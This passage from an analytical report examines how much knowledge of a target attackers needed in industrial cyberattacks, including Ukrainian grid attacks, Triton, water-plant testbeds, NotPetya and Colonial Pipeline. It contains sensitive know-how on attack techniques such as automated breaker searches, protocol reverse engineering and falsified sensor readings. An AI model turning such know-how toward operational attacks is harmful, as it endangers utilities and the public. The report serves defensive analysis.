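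Cary and Cebul acknowledge that the attackers still had to put the searching modules on particular parts of the network. Slowik thinks they probably copied the launcher first, then checked what equipment each computer could reach before choosing a module for it. So the automated search replaced only the last step of the reconnaissance, after people had done the rest.

Cary and Cebul also say that two of the modules relied on information the attackers had collected in 2015. This is a little puzzling, because the 2015 attack hit regional distribution companies and the 2016 attack hit Ukrenergo, which runs the national transmission network. The addresses of equipment at one company should be useless at another. The attackers may have entered Ukrenergo's network in 2015 as well, since CISA mentions intrusions at three further organisations whose operations weren't disrupted. Or they may have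 remembered how the protocols worked in practice. Either way, they had to survey the network again in December 2016.

### What the automation cost

A search can find equipment without revealing what the equipment is for. The module that searched the local network tried every address in turn, which Slowik calls a blunt and exceptionally noisy method. The module that needed no settings switched every matching item on and then off, regardless of its initial state. Neither could tell a breaker that fed a whole district from one that fed a single street. This hardly matters to an attacker who wants a simple blackout, since opening more breakers only makes the blackout larger, but it would matter a great deal to one who wanted to overload a particular line.

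General knowledge of how grids work could make up for some of the missing details about the target. The attackers had prepared a version that combined the two searching modules and set it to run on 20 December. Slowik suggests they may have combined the modules to get around a common safeguard, which prevents electric arcs by keeping some switches from opening while the circuit breakers are closed. An engineer could expect to find this safeguard at many substations without having seen the plans for this one.

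Power came back after just over an hour, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*, compared with up to six hours in 2015. Cary and Cebul's introduction therefore overstates the outage by describing several hours of darkness. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes, puts the loss at about 200 megawatts, or a fifth of Kyiv's consumption. The attackers tried to disrupt hundreds of control systems but reached fewer, so the automated attack had less effect than the manual one a year earlier.

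The attackers also made a more precise attempt to disable protective relays, which detect dangerous conditions, such as excessive current, and disconnect equipment before it burns out. One of their tools was designed to make a Siemens relay stop responding by exploiting a known flaw, for which a fix had been available since 2015. The tool contained a list of the relays' addresses, but it failed because a programming mistake reversed each address before use, sending the messages to the wrong places.

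In 2018 Slowik thought this tool was meant to interfere with the operators' control and delay the recovery. A year later he concluded, as SecurityWeek reported, that the attackers expected the operators to restore power quickly without realising that the relays were no longer protecting the lines. A surge could then have damaged transmission equipment and extended the outage to months. Dragos therefore describes the blackout as only a first step towards an attack on the grid's protection.

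Slowik inferred this aim from the order of events and from what the relays do, and nobody has published evidence of what the attackers planned. He also doubts that the attack would have caused damage even if the tool had worked, because the substation may have had other safeguards. To predict the result, the attackers would have needed to know what safeguards the substation had and how the staff would restore power. They could not have gained this knowledge, called process comprehension, by searching the network for devices.

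But the attackers had a list of addresses, and their own code garbled it, so the failure was not caused by missing information about the target. A test on a relay of the same make would presumably have exposed the mistake. Stuxnet's developers evidently did much more testing, which suggests that precision takes substantial resources partly because attackers have to check that their knowledge and their code work together.

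Industroyer's modular design did make it easier to reuse. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* warned in 2017 that the attackers had built it as a framework for use against grids in other countries. They would have needed new modules in many places, because North American companies generally use a different protocol from the two European ones. Cary and Cebul think the program would need significant modifications before it could be used against other grids. They add that attackers who want to reuse a program this way may have to accept less certainty about its effect, and that because industrial sites vary, they may be able to cause only disruption, not destruction.

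### 2022: built-in settings and borrowed software

The attackers' next known grid malware, Industroyer2, was less automated. It reused the part of the original program that opens breakers through one of the European protocols. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2023), the attackers wrote details of eight high-voltage substations directly into the code, including network addresses and the values the equipment used in its messages. The devices were in several separate parts of the network. This is stronger evidence of reconnaissance than the good coordination in 2015, because the code contains facts that nobody could have guessed.

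By 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, the attackers had entered the network of a regional energy company, and they had at least 51 days to learn about it. Nobody has established how they got in or how they moved from the office network to the control network. On 8 April they scheduled the program to run at 5:10 p.m. A wiping program was to erase its traces from the same computer ten minutes later, and others were to destroy machines the staff needed for recovery.

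Defenders from the company, ESET, and the Ukrainian government stopped the attack before it could cut off power. Idaho National Laboratory estimates that more than two million people could have been affected, but no one can know whether all the settings would have worked.

Writing the targets into the program made the attack more precise than Industroyer's searches, because the program could go straight to the chosen equipment without probing every address on the network, which defenders are more likely to notice. But the program would work only if the company left its equipment unchanged, and the attackers could not have used the same copy against anyone else. Their knowledge was also narrower than the knowledge behind Stuxnet, since they only had to identify and open breakers, not predict how a delicate machine would respond over several months.

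In October 2022 Sandworm used a different approach. The American security company Mandiant investigated the attack and published its findings in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023). The attackers had been in the victim's network since at least June. They gained access to the computer that hosted the substation control system and may have been able to use that system for up to three months.

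The control system was MicroSCADA, which is now owned by Hitachi Energy and has its own programming language for operating equipment. The victim ran an outdated version that accepted programs in this language by default. On 10 October the attackers used a tool that came with MicroSCADA to run a program of their own. Proska and colleagues could not recover the program, but they think it probably sent commands to open breakers. MicroSCADA would have translated the commands into the protocol each substation used and passed them on. The attackers therefore did not need to write protocol modules, as they had in 2016, or provide a network address for every device. Power failed, but Proska and colleagues do not give the size of the outage.

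This resembles the 2015 attack, except that this time the attackers gave the commands through a program instead of working at a screen. In both cases they used records the victim's engineers had already made of which equipment was where. They presumably still had to learn which entries stood for breakers, but they could look that up in the system itself.

A file dated 23 September suggests that the attackers had prepared their method by then, perhaps two months after reaching the control system. Proska and colleagues conclude that Sandworm could quickly develop similar methods for other makers' systems. This may be true, but two months is probably too short an estimate for an unfamiliar product. The wiping module in the 2016 malware had looked for MicroSCADA files, so the group had known this product for about six years.

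### Whether the attackers needed fewer particulars

| Attack | In the victim's network | How the attackers identified the breakers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Six months or more | From the companies' own control systems | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours |
| December 2016 | Since October at the latest, possibly since January | Partly from settings files, partly by automated search | Parts of Kyiv and its region lost power for just over an hour |
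| April 2022 | At least 51 days | From reconnaissance, with the details written into the program | Defenders stopped it |
| October 2022 | Since June at the latest | Probably from the victim's own control software | An outage of unpublished size |

These figures don't show that the attackers became steadily faster at collecting particulars. Industroyer2 may have taken less time than the 2015 attack, but the October 2022 attackers spent about four months inside. Most of the figures are minimum estimates, and they include any time the attackers spent waiting. The October attackers seem to have had their method ready more than two weeks before they used it, on the first day of a wave of missile attacks on Ukrainian infrastructure. Proska and colleagues lack the evidence to say whether the timing was deliberate.

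There is better evidence that the attackers found ways to avoid knowing some particulars in advance. Industroyer could search for devices once it was running, and MicroSCADA already held the victim's records of its equipment. The particulars mattered as much as before, because a command has to reach a real breaker at its address, but software could find some of them after the attackers had access. The attackers did not move steadily in this direction, since the later Industroyer2 relied on particulars they had collected beforehand.

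Sandworm also began to attempt less. Proska and colleagues note that the 2015 and 2016 attacks each combined several kinds of disruption, such as disabling converters, backup supplies or relays, while the 2022 attacks on control equipment did little beyond sending unauthorised commands. They think this probably reflects the faster pace of wartime operations. An attacker who only wants to open breakers doesn't have to find out how the backup power works or which relays protect which lines. This fits Assante and Lee's ranking of attacks by difficulty. In that sense Sandworm did need to know less about its target in 2022, mainly because it settled for a cruder result.

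Sandworm's experience makes it hard to say how much a newer attacker would need to know about a target. By October 2022 the group had been attacking Ukrainian power companies for at least seven years, and had learned about their equipment and perhaps about how their staff respond to attacks. Such an attacker could read the protocol standards and copy the published methods, but would have to get inside a company's network to learn which breakers its control system operates.

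## Triton and the safety controllers of a Saudi plant, 2017

In 2017, a year after Sandworm failed to disable the protective relays at a Ukrainian substation, other attackers targeted the safety equipment of a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) describes their malware, known as Triton or Trisis, as the first publicly known program built to attack a safety instrumented system. The case mainly concerns product knowledge, because the attackers had to learn how one make of controller communicates, which nobody had published.

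Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) identifies the refinery as Petro Rabigh, on the Red Sea coast. A few months later, Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues wrote in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) that no outsider had confidently identified the company. The identification is probably right, since E&E News drew on the recollections of Julian Gutmanis, who investigated the attack for Saudi Aramco, a 37.5 percent owner of Petro Rabigh.

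### What a safety system does

A safety instrumented system monitors an industrial process for dangerous conditions and stops it before they cause an accident. For example, it may halt a spinning machine or cut off gas to overheating equipment. It works independently of the ordinary controllers, so it should still respond when they fail or receive bad instructions. Engineers study what could go wrong at a plant and then write safety logic for those hazards. As Dragos points out, two plants that buy the same safety controllers therefore end up with different safety systems.

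The refinery used Triconex controllers, made by Schneider Electric. Each has three processors that run the same program, and the controller acts on the majority result. If one processor's result differs from the other two, the controller takes that processor out of service. Engineers generally design safety controllers on the principle that an unnecessary shutdown is better than letting a dangerous plant keep running.

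A plant with a disabled safety system runs normally until something else goes wrong, by accident or because the attackers arrange it. Then the automatic shutdown that should have prevented a disaster doesn't happen. Some of the refinery's Triconex controllers protected its burners and its sulphur recovery process. A failure there could have caused explosions and released toxic gas, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. Mechanical protections such as relief valves might still have helped. Dragos thought an attack of this kind could kill people, but not easily, and probably not directly.

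### From the office network to the safety controllers

Accounts of when the intruders arrived differ by almost three years. Miller, Staves and colleagues (2021), in *Looking Back to Look Forward*, say the intruders had been in the company's office network since 2014. Jeffries and colleagues say the intruders were there for at least a year before reaching the safety system. According to the American indictment, as summarised by Dark Reading, they first got into that network in May 2017. A copy of the FBI's wanted notice on ccinfo.nl dates the alleged conspiracy from August 2014, but the notice covers energy facilities in several places, so it doesn't show that anyone was inside this refinery that early.

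According to E&E News, a poorly configured firewall let the attackers in. The indictment says they then collected technical logs about the Triconex systems, including old records from the plant's data historian. They used the historian and stolen passwords to reach an engineering workstation connected to the safety controllers. They installed a backdoor there and studied how the workstation and the controllers communicated.

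They also learned that a physical key on each controller determined whether anyone could change its program. Schneider advised customers never to leave the key in the "program" position, but the refinery had left the keys in some controllers in that position. An attacker who had read only the manufacturer's advice would have expected those controllers to be locked. This fits Joyce's remark about the gap between how a network is planned and how it is used.

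The attackers installed an early version of Triton on one of the unlocked controllers, and within minutes the safety system shut the refinery down. Staff did not recognise this as an attack. Jeffries and colleagues report that the refinery's main source of support for its safety system could not at first diagnose the failures as a security problem. The attackers had disguised the malware as a Triconex program for analysing logs, and CyberScoop's *Trisis has the security world spooked, stumped and searching for answers* says Schneider's own technicians initially took it for everyday software.

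Several weeks later the attackers tried again with an updated version, which copied itself to other Triconex controllers over a matter of hours before it too caused a shutdown. *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*, the Society of Environmental Journalists' extract from the E&E News article, opens with a shutdown on 4 August 2017, evidently this one. The shutdown took part of the complex offline on a weekend evening, and engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. This time the company called in security specialists, who found the malware.

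According to the indictment, the attackers returned once more, broke into a file server that held business records, and looked for information on how the refinery had responded to the shutdown. Dark Reading presumes they wanted to make recovery from another attack harder. Sandworm had also needed to know how its victims would restore power, and in both cases the attackers could get this information only from the victim.

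### The Russian research institute

SecurityWeek reported that some analysts first linked the attack to Iran. In 2018 the security company FireEye, whose Mandiant division had investigated at the refinery, concluded with high confidence that a Russian government research institute had developed the malware. The US Treasury sanctioned the institute in 2020.

In March 2022 the American authorities unsealed charges against Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* identifies the institute as the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, known by its Russian initials as TsNIIKhM. The department alleges that between February and July 2018 the attackers researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to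 break into the company that owned them. It notes that an indictment is only an allegation, but this indictment is the source of most of the detailed public information about what the attackers did inside the refinery.

### Learning an unpublished protocol

Engineers program Triconex controllers with Schneider's software, which communicates with them through a proprietary protocol called TriStation. Netresec's *Reverse Engineering Proprietary ICS Protocols* says that no public specification existed at the time and that Wireshark, a widely used program for reading network traffic, could not interpret the protocol.

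Knowledge of TriStation is therefore the least accessible kind of product knowledge. The attackers could not deduce how TriStation worked or look it up, but once they had learned it, they could use that knowledge at any site with compatible controllers.

The defenders' experience suggests how hard the protocol was to learn. According to Netresec, Steve Miller, who analysed Triton at FireEye, could not get any recordings of TriStation traffic. The only real example he found was one message written out as text. Even with the malware to study, he found it very difficult to work out what its messages meant.

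The attackers had better material to work from. Dark Reading's *FireEye Finds New Clues in TRITON/TRISIS Attack* reports that FireEye later noticed that Triton's version of the protocol took some of its capabilities from Schneider's own software. SecurityWeek says the developers had reverse engineered a legitimate file, taking a finished program apart to see how it worked. They could also study the workstation at the refinery. Dragos assumed, based on how such attacks normally proceed, that the attackers tested the malware on their own equipment.

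Nozomi Networks' *New TRITON Analysis Tool* describes how the industrial security company's researchers learned the TriStation protocol after the attack. They extracted some of it from the malware and worked out more by recording traffic from a Triconex controller in their laboratory. They also released an add-on that lets Wireshark interpret TriStation messages. Part of what the attackers had to discover is now public, so a developer could try to filter it from training data.

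Some of what Triton did required more than knowledge of the protocol. Schneider found a previously unknown flaw in the controllers' firmware, their built-in software, and said it had helped the attackers take control. Jeffries and colleagues also describe the malware as exploiting this flaw, which affected several firmware versions for one processor model. Dragos had written in December 2017, before Schneider's finding, that the malware exploited no real vulnerability and depended only on understanding the controllers and the plant. Dragos was wrong about the vulnerability, and the attackers needed more product knowledge than its account implied.

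### One product at thousands of sites

Cary and Cebul's figure of 18,000 other sites with the same safety device makes this knowledge look very valuable. Cisco gives a lower figure, more than 15,000. The malware would have worked at fewer sites than either figure suggests, because newer Triconex models were not vulnerable to it and a locked controller would have rejected the change.

Dragos argued that moving the attack even to another site with the same controllers would be extremely difficult. The attackers would have to make sure the malware found the right place in the controller's memory, and write new safety logic to suit the other plant's process. Dragos thought this would mean repeating most of the effort. It also thought the attackers had chosen the refinery first and built malware for Triconex because the refinery used it.

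This argument is convincing about the process but less so about gaining control of the controllers. Dragos had not seen the two files that contained the replacement logic, and it did not yet know about the flaw in the firmware. Jimmy Wylie, Dragos's lead analyst for Triton, later described the malware in *TRISIS Takeaways* as a tool for keeping access to a safety controller, probably for use alongside an attack on the ordinary control system. If he is right, much of the program is specific to Triconex and little of it to the refinery, so attackers could presumably reuse it against the same model with the same firmware. They would still have to find out what the controller protected at the new site, and what would happen if it stopped doing so.

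Attackers would also have to reach the controller. In 2019 FireEye disclosed that it had found the group behind Triton, with new custom tools, at a second critical infrastructure facility. Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON* reports that the intruders spent almost a year in that network before they got to the engineering workstation for the safety system. Whatever they had already learned about safety controllers, they still had to do reconnaissance and move from one computer to another.

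### Why the attack failed

Cary and Cebul blame the shutdown on an error in the malware's code, which forced the safety system into its fail-safe state. Jeffries and colleagues say that the system shut down when a check on the code failed, and that the malware could not get past the controller's internal protections. These explanations could both be right, since a programming error could have made the check fail. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* suggests instead that the attackers may have triggered the shutdown by accident while learning how the system worked.

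None of these explanations involves a lack of knowledge about the refinery's process. The attackers had found the right workstation and controllers that would accept a new program, and the attack failed before their understanding of burners or sulphur could matter. It is harder to tell whether they understood how a Triconex controller checks its programs and made a coding mistake, or did not know the product's checks well enough.

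The two attempts are some evidence for the second explanation. The first version caused a shutdown within minutes, while the second spread for hours, so the attackers had probably learned something about the controllers in between. But they might just have fixed one programming error and left another. Jeffries and colleagues report that researchers have since confirmed in test environments that the malware can do what its makers intended, so the basic method was sound.

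Careful testing on a controller of the same model should have exposed a fault that appeared within minutes. The attackers may have done little testing, or their test controller may have been set up differently from the refinery's. The published evidence doesn't show which. If the setup was different, the attack failed partly because the attackers lacked knowledge of the target, though what they lacked was knowledge of the controller's settings rather than the plant's chemistry.

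### The physical effect the attackers wanted

FireEye, as quoted by Security Affairs, concluded with "moderate confidence" that the attackers were developing the ability to cause physical damage and had shut the refinery down by accident. The Department of Justice alleges that they designed Triton to make the safety system operate unsafely while it appeared to work normally. This would have let them damage the refinery and injure people nearby, but they may not have decided to do so and may have wanted to keep the ability for later.

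The attackers probably wanted more than a shutdown. Wylie points out that they could have caused one more simply, for example by loading a different program or sending direct commands. This is a good argument, although in 2017 Dragos had called a shutdown the most likely result of an attack on a safety system, because it requires much less knowledge of the plant than physical damage does.

To cause an explosion, the attackers would have had to find a point in the process where only the safety system prevented one, with no mechanical protection behind it, and then push the process into danger there. Dragos doubted that anyone could learn this by spying on computers alone, much as Langner doubted it in the case of Natanz. Dragos compared the effort to what went into Industroyer. The indictment, as Dark Reading summarises it, alleges that Gladkikh and his partners had learned enough to interfere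 with the refinery's safety shutdown and cause a catastrophic failure. Knowing how to stop a shutdown is only part of what they would have needed, and the public accounts don't describe a plan for making the process dangerous.

The replacement logic files might have shown which hazards the attackers meant to leave unguarded. Dragos never received them and said it could not determine their precise effect on the refinery. McAfee's *Triton Malware Spearheads Latest Attacks on Industrial Systems* also calls the goal unclear, because the accidental shutdown exposed the attack before the attackers could go further.

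## Laboratory tests of what an attacker must learn about a plant

The Triton attackers set off the safety system before anyone could tell how well they understood the refinery. In a laboratory, researchers can give an attacker access to the controls from the start and see what else the attacker has to learn. They can't do this at a working plant, so the evidence comes mainly from small water plants built for research and computer models of chemical plants.

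### Flooding a tank without anyone noticing

Green, Krotofil and Abbasi (2017) coined the term "process comprehension" in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*. They wanted to know why people describe attacks on industrial control systems as both easy and impossible. Their testbed used typical utility equipment to move water between two tanks. A PLC ran the pump and valves, and a touchscreen showed local operators what was happening. A data historian kept records, and a separate remote terminal unit reported to a distant control centre. The attacker aimed to pump water from the first tank into the second until the second overflowed, without the operators noticing in time.

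Much of the attacker's effort went into concealment. An intruder in an office network can often hide by erasing log files, but that would not hide a flooded tank. The attacker therefore had to find all the screens, records and alarms that might reveal the flood, and deal with them before starting the pump.

The attacker also had to learn what the plant's labels meant. Every reading and command in a control system has an address, called a point, and engineers may also give it a readable name, such as "Valve 1". Green and colleagues say that matching these labels to physical equipment is among the most time-consuming parts of the work. The difficulty depends on where the attacker gets the control program. An engineer's copy has titles and comments that explain each step, but a copy from the PLC may contain only addresses, which are extremely difficult to interpret without other documents.

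No single source contained everything the attacker needed.

| What the attacker had to know | Where it could be found | Why it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Which pump and valve fill the second tank | Piping diagram or operators' screens | To cause the flood |
| Which address belongs to each device | Engineers' project files or the historian's settings | Commands use addresses |
| Which operating mode allows manual control | Control program | The program blocks the commands in the other mode |
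| What the operators see, and which values are normal | Touchscreen settings and network traffic | False readings have to look ordinary |
| Which other sensors would reveal the flood | Piping diagram | One sensor reported straight to the remote terminal unit |
| When the remote unit reports, and how often its link fails | Service agreements and network traffic | To judge whether silence would worry anyone |
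| How long the pump can run dry | Manufacturer's specification | People might hear a damaged pump |

Only the pump's limit is product knowledge, which manufacturers often publish. The rest are target particulars, which an owner would normally keep private. But an attacker who didn't mind being discovered could flood the tank knowing only the first three.

Green and colleagues worked through the attack in two ways. In the first, the attacker sat on the network between the PLC and the touchscreen and replaced the true readings with constant, normal-looking ones. In the second, the attacker falsified the water level inside the PLC, so both the touchscreen and the historian received the false value. The second approach required less knowledge of the plant's displays and more of how that model of PLC works inside. It also left the remote terminal unit's own sensor untouched, so the attacker would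 have had to compromise that device too.

The attacker using the second approach had to know which electrical connection carried the level reading. This was easy to work out on the testbed, because only one sensor of that type was connected and its value was the one that changed. Cary and Cebul note that a PLC can handle hundreds of sensors and actuators, so this method would often fail in a real plant.

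Green and colleagues find it "hard to believe" that attackers with limited resources, using only public tools, could manipulate a chosen process and avoid detection. They think that without detailed knowledge, such attackers would probably cause only obvious disruption. They didn't test this, since no inexperienced attacker tried to flood the tank. They also assumed that the attacker was already inside the network. They show that ordinary hacking tools can retrieve many of the necessary files from engineers' computers and backup servers, so their doubts about low-skilled attackers depend more on how hard the files are to combine and understand than on how well the owner protects them.

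They also expect an attacker to repeat this work at each site, because plants vary so much that only the techniques would carry over. They make an exception for the crudest step, knocking the remote terminal unit offline, which might work wherever a company had installed the same device. They warn about a common service that gives standardised access to industrial equipment, because an attacker who reaches it doesn't have to reconstruct the labels.

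### Control of the equipment is not enough

Marina Krotofil, one of the three researchers, has also studied attacks on much more complicated processes. For her doctoral thesis, *Security of Cyber Physical Systems* (2023), she adapted computer models of two chemical plants for security experiments. One was a model of the Tennessee Eastman process, and the other was a model of a plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of glues and paints.

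She divides an attack into access, discovery, control, damage and cleanup. Control and damage are separate stages because an attacker who can move every valve still has to work out which movements will do the intended harm. Her main example is an attack on the vinyl acetate plant meant to cause lasting economic damage. The attacker has to know how the reactions respond to a change and which responses cost the owner money without making the staff shut the plant down.

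Experts at a real water plant had similar trouble. The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) in Singapore treats five gallons of water a minute in six stages. Umer, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems*, report that researchers once designed attacks on the plant by hand. Some of the attacks didn't have the intended effect and some had no effect, even though the plant is far smaller than one that serves a city. This is better evidence for the importance of process comprehension than the tank experiment, because the researchers had legitimate access to the whole plant and still mispredicted how it would respond.

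These tests are weaker evidence that the missing knowledge could not be derived. The Singapore researchers could presumably look up any fact about their own plant, and Krotofil had complete models of hers. They lacked an understanding of how the parts would behave together, which someone with enough engineering skill or computing power might work out. Krotofil says one chapter owes its scientific credibility to consultations with Pawel Gurikov, who supported her work on chemical processes. An attacker might get the same kind of help from a textbook, a colleague or a capable AI model.

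In one of Krotofil's experiments, mathematics could replace some knowledge of the plant. She studied attacks that block new readings, so the controller keeps acting on an old one. The damage depends on which reading the controller is left with, and the attacker can't know whether a more useful one is about to arrive. She treated this as an optimal stopping problem, like that of a house seller who must accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. Methods for such problems can improve the attacker's timing without knowing in advance how the readings will change.

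Hiding the damage from a careful defender may be harder. Krotofil developed a way to detect false readings by comparing groups of related sensors. To defeat this check, an attacker has to know which sensors normally vary together and falsify their readings consistently.

### Learning the process from its records

If an attacker can get a plant's details but has trouble understanding them, a computer might help interpret them. Cary and Cebul argued in 2020 that a model trained on a plant's stored records could partly stand in for the plant. They relied on a 2019 experiment by Yuqi Chen and colleagues, who trained machine learning models on the historian records of a water treatment testbed. A second program tried random combinations of settings on the models to find the ones that overflowed a tank fastest. It found 27 attacks, and further tests showed that the attacks could also work on the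 real testbed.

An attacker with such a model could rehearse without a replica like the one Stuxnet's developers apparently built. Cary and Cebul are not entirely consistent about how much reconnaissance this would save, since they say that its scope would not narrow but also that records from the historian alone reduce the need to explore other parts of the network. The attacker would still have to steal the records, write code for the plant's protocols and put that code in the right places. Cary and Cebul conclude that modelling would help only states that can already attack industrial systems.

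In a 2017 experiment, Cheng Feng and colleagues trained a program to invent sensor readings. The false readings led controllers in a water plant and a gas pipeline testbed to make harmful adjustments without triggering the intrusion detection system. But the method might fail against a more sensitive alarm, or at a plant that normally runs well within its safe limits. An attacker would have to know how sensitive the target's alarm is and how close to its safe limits the plant normally runs.

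Umer and colleagues automated the search for attacks on SWaT. Their program searched data recorded during 36 expert-designed attacks for combinations of sensor readings and equipment states that occurred together. It found 835,020 combinations, most of which also matched normal operation. After the researchers removed those, 117,960 possible attacks remained.

They tried 24 of these, chosen at random, on the working plant. Nineteen had some effect, two had none, and three matched how the plant was already operating. Several raised the water level in a tank or disturbed the chemical dosing, but the researchers counted even a pump that started and soon stopped as an effect. Eight of the 24 needed extra settings first, in some cases because the plant's built-in safeguards would otherwise have blocked them.

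Umer and colleagues say their patterns require no design knowledge. This is true of the program but not of the whole method, because the 36 original attacks contained a good deal of expert knowledge about SWaT. An attacker at an unfamiliar plant would have no recordings of earlier attacks to learn from. The huge total is also less impressive than it looks, because the program used only 15 sensors and actuators, and several of the patterns the researchers tried led to the same overflowing tank.

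More recently, Sheng and Zhao (2026) started from network traffic in *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization*. They wanted to give defenders a fuller view of a plant than its historian provides. At SWaT, more than 95 percent of the messages that carry sensor readings or equipment states pass between controllers and never reach the historian. Many of these messages repeat the same measurements, so the historian doesn't necessarily lack 95 percent of the measurements, but a model trained only on stored records would miss some of what happens in the plant.

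The messages are hard to read because each plant packs its values together in its own way. A message of 129 bytes has 128 places where one value might end and the next begin, so there are about 10<sup>38</sup> ways to divide it. Sheng and Zhao's program looks for regularly repeated messages, searches for sensible divisions, and compares the resulting numbers with the historian's records to identify what each one measures. From 35 minutes of traffic, it correctly identified 35 of 36 changing values at SWaT and 26 of 28 at a second water testbed. The best of six earlier methods correctly identified 21 and 14.

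These results are impressive, but they depend on a fairly lenient test. A value counted as correct if it matched at least 95 percent of the historian's records. When Sheng and Zhao required a perfect match at SWaT, the score fell to 24 of 36, and they attribute most of the difference to timing. The program also can't read encrypted traffic or messages whose layout changes. It takes the names of the values from the historian, so this arbitrary part of the knowledge still has to come from the plant.

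Values that stay constant are particularly hard to learn this way. The program identified only one of the six constant values that Sheng and Zhao could check at the two plants. In a separate test on messages between controllers, it found 12 of 13 values, and the one it missed belonged to a valve that never moved. Emergency equipment may stay in one position for months, so an attacker who only watches a plant during normal operation may learn least about the devices most likely to stop an attack.

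The control program would show how the plant is supposed to react, but it may be closely guarded. *SRLR* (2025), a defensive proposal for recovering control logic from system logs and network traffic, reports from experience that several state-owned operators classed their PLC code as confidential and would not share it even with the security firms they hired. Some suppliers also withheld parts of the code from the operators. *PCaaD* (2021) describes the more ambitious aim of gaining complete process comprehension from the PLCs alone, without disturbing them or alerting anyone. It calls this the "holy grail", which suggests that attackers were far from achieving it.

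### Reconnaissance that gives the attacker away

An attacker can learn more by sending commands and watching how the equipment responds, but this is risky. Sheng and Zhao rule it out at a working plant, even for defenders, because changing a controller's behaviour can make the plant unsafe. Umer and colleagues ended each of their trials within seven minutes, partly to avoid a major fault. An intruder who experimented on a live plant would run the same risk and might also alert the staff.

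Even a program meant only to gather information can disrupt a plant. In 2014, a copy of Havex reportedly caused an emergency shutdown that exposed it. Cary and Cebul take this account from a 2018 history of industrial cyber incidents by Kevin Hemsley and Ronald Fisher, and a single second-hand report can't show how often such accidents happen. If the report is accurate, the attackers failed to predict how the plant would respond to their program.

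Attackers can more safely listen to traffic or copy files from an engineer's computer, but both can take a long time. Cary and Cebul want the American government to send specialists during that time to search industrial networks for intruders. Green and colleagues recommend that owners restrict access to the documents that link addresses to physical devices, and monitor who opens them. Both proposals assume that attackers need details about a plant badly enough to risk discovery.

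### What a testbed leaves out

Testbeds probably make process comprehension look easier than it is. They have fewer devices than most real plants, and researchers often know which part of the process they want to disturb before they begin. Cary and Cebul point out that the testbed in Chen's experiment had no mechanical protections, which might have prevented the damage. Testbeds also rarely reproduce the habits of experienced staff, who may notice an odd noise or distrust a reading that never changes.

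The experiments don't measure how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. Green and colleagues list what an attacker needs but don't report how long each item took to find, or how often an attack failed without it. A better test would give several teams the same access but different documents, then compare their results.

SWaT is also poorly suited to testing whether an AI model can understand an unfamiliar plant. Researchers have published its design and large amounts of its data, including recordings of attacks, so a model that does well on it may have learned about the plant in training.

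## Attacks that needed little knowledge of their victims

The attackers in the laboratory had to study a plant because they wanted to cause one specific effect in it. Many real attackers have less specific aims. Some want money, and some will accept almost any damage to almost any victim. The White House called one attack of the second kind the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history, and the people behind it probably knew nothing about most of the companies they harmed.

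### NotPetya, 2017

On 27 June 2017, a program called NotPetya began disabling computers across Ukraine, and within hours it had reached companies on several continents. It demanded a ransom but had no working way to restore a victim's files, so analysts concluded that its creators wanted to destroy data rather than collect ransoms. American prosecutors later charged six Russian military intelligence officers from the unit behind Sandworm, the hacking group that had cut power to part of Kyiv six months before NotPetya.

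The attackers got in through M.E.Doc, accounting and tax software that many companies in Ukraine use. They broke into its maker, a small family firm, and hid a backdoor in the updates it sent to customers. Researchers at ESET found the backdoor in updates from as early as April 2017, and thought it very unlikely that anyone could have written it without the program's source code. So the attackers did study one target closely, because they had to learn how the firm distributed its software and how to add code that its developers would not notice.

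They did not have to study the customers. From each infected computer, NotPetya spread across the local network by exploiting Windows flaws for which many companies had not installed Microsoft's fixes, and by collecting passwords from the computer's memory and trying them on neighbouring machines. Those passwords were private target particulars that nobody could have derived, but the program found and used them without any person having to learn them. Industroyer's searching modules had worked in a similar way, except that somebody had to place them where they could reach a substation's equipment, while NotPetya could use almost any Windows computer.

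The backdoor would have allowed a much more selective attack. ESET found that it collected the official registration numbers of companies in Ukraine, so the attackers could have worked out whose computer they were on and chosen victims individually. They don't seem to have used the destructive program that way. Once the program was spreading by itself, they could not control where it went, and it also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft.

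Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to President Trump, confirmed to Wired in 2018 that the American government put the total damage at more than $10 billion. This is a rough estimate, but the prosecutors attributed almost $1 billion to three victims: a hospital group in Pennsylvania, a FedEx subsidiary and a drug manufacturer. The Danish shipping company Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million. Its chairman said that staff had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, which took ten days. Wired traced the infection to a single computer in Maersk's Odessa office, on which a finance executive had asked for M.E.Doc to be installed. The gates at Maersk's port terminals stopped working and lorries queued outside, although the attackers did not need to know how a port terminal operates.

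M.E.Doc's maker was the real target, and the attackers knew it well. But this gives little support to the claim about target particulars. If detailed knowledge of one small software firm is enough to stop a global shipping company, then the shipping company's own particulars were not much of an obstacle. The attackers did, however, give up any control over who suffered and how badly.

### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

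An attack on an office network can also stop a physical service without reaching the systems that control it. Colonial Pipeline carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the American East Coast. On 7 May 2021 an employee found a ransom note from DarkSide, a criminal group that had copied the company's data and locked its office computers. The company shut down the pipeline, although investigators from Mandiant later found no evidence that the intruders had reached its control systems. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told the Senate that the group had come in through an old remote-access account that required only a password.

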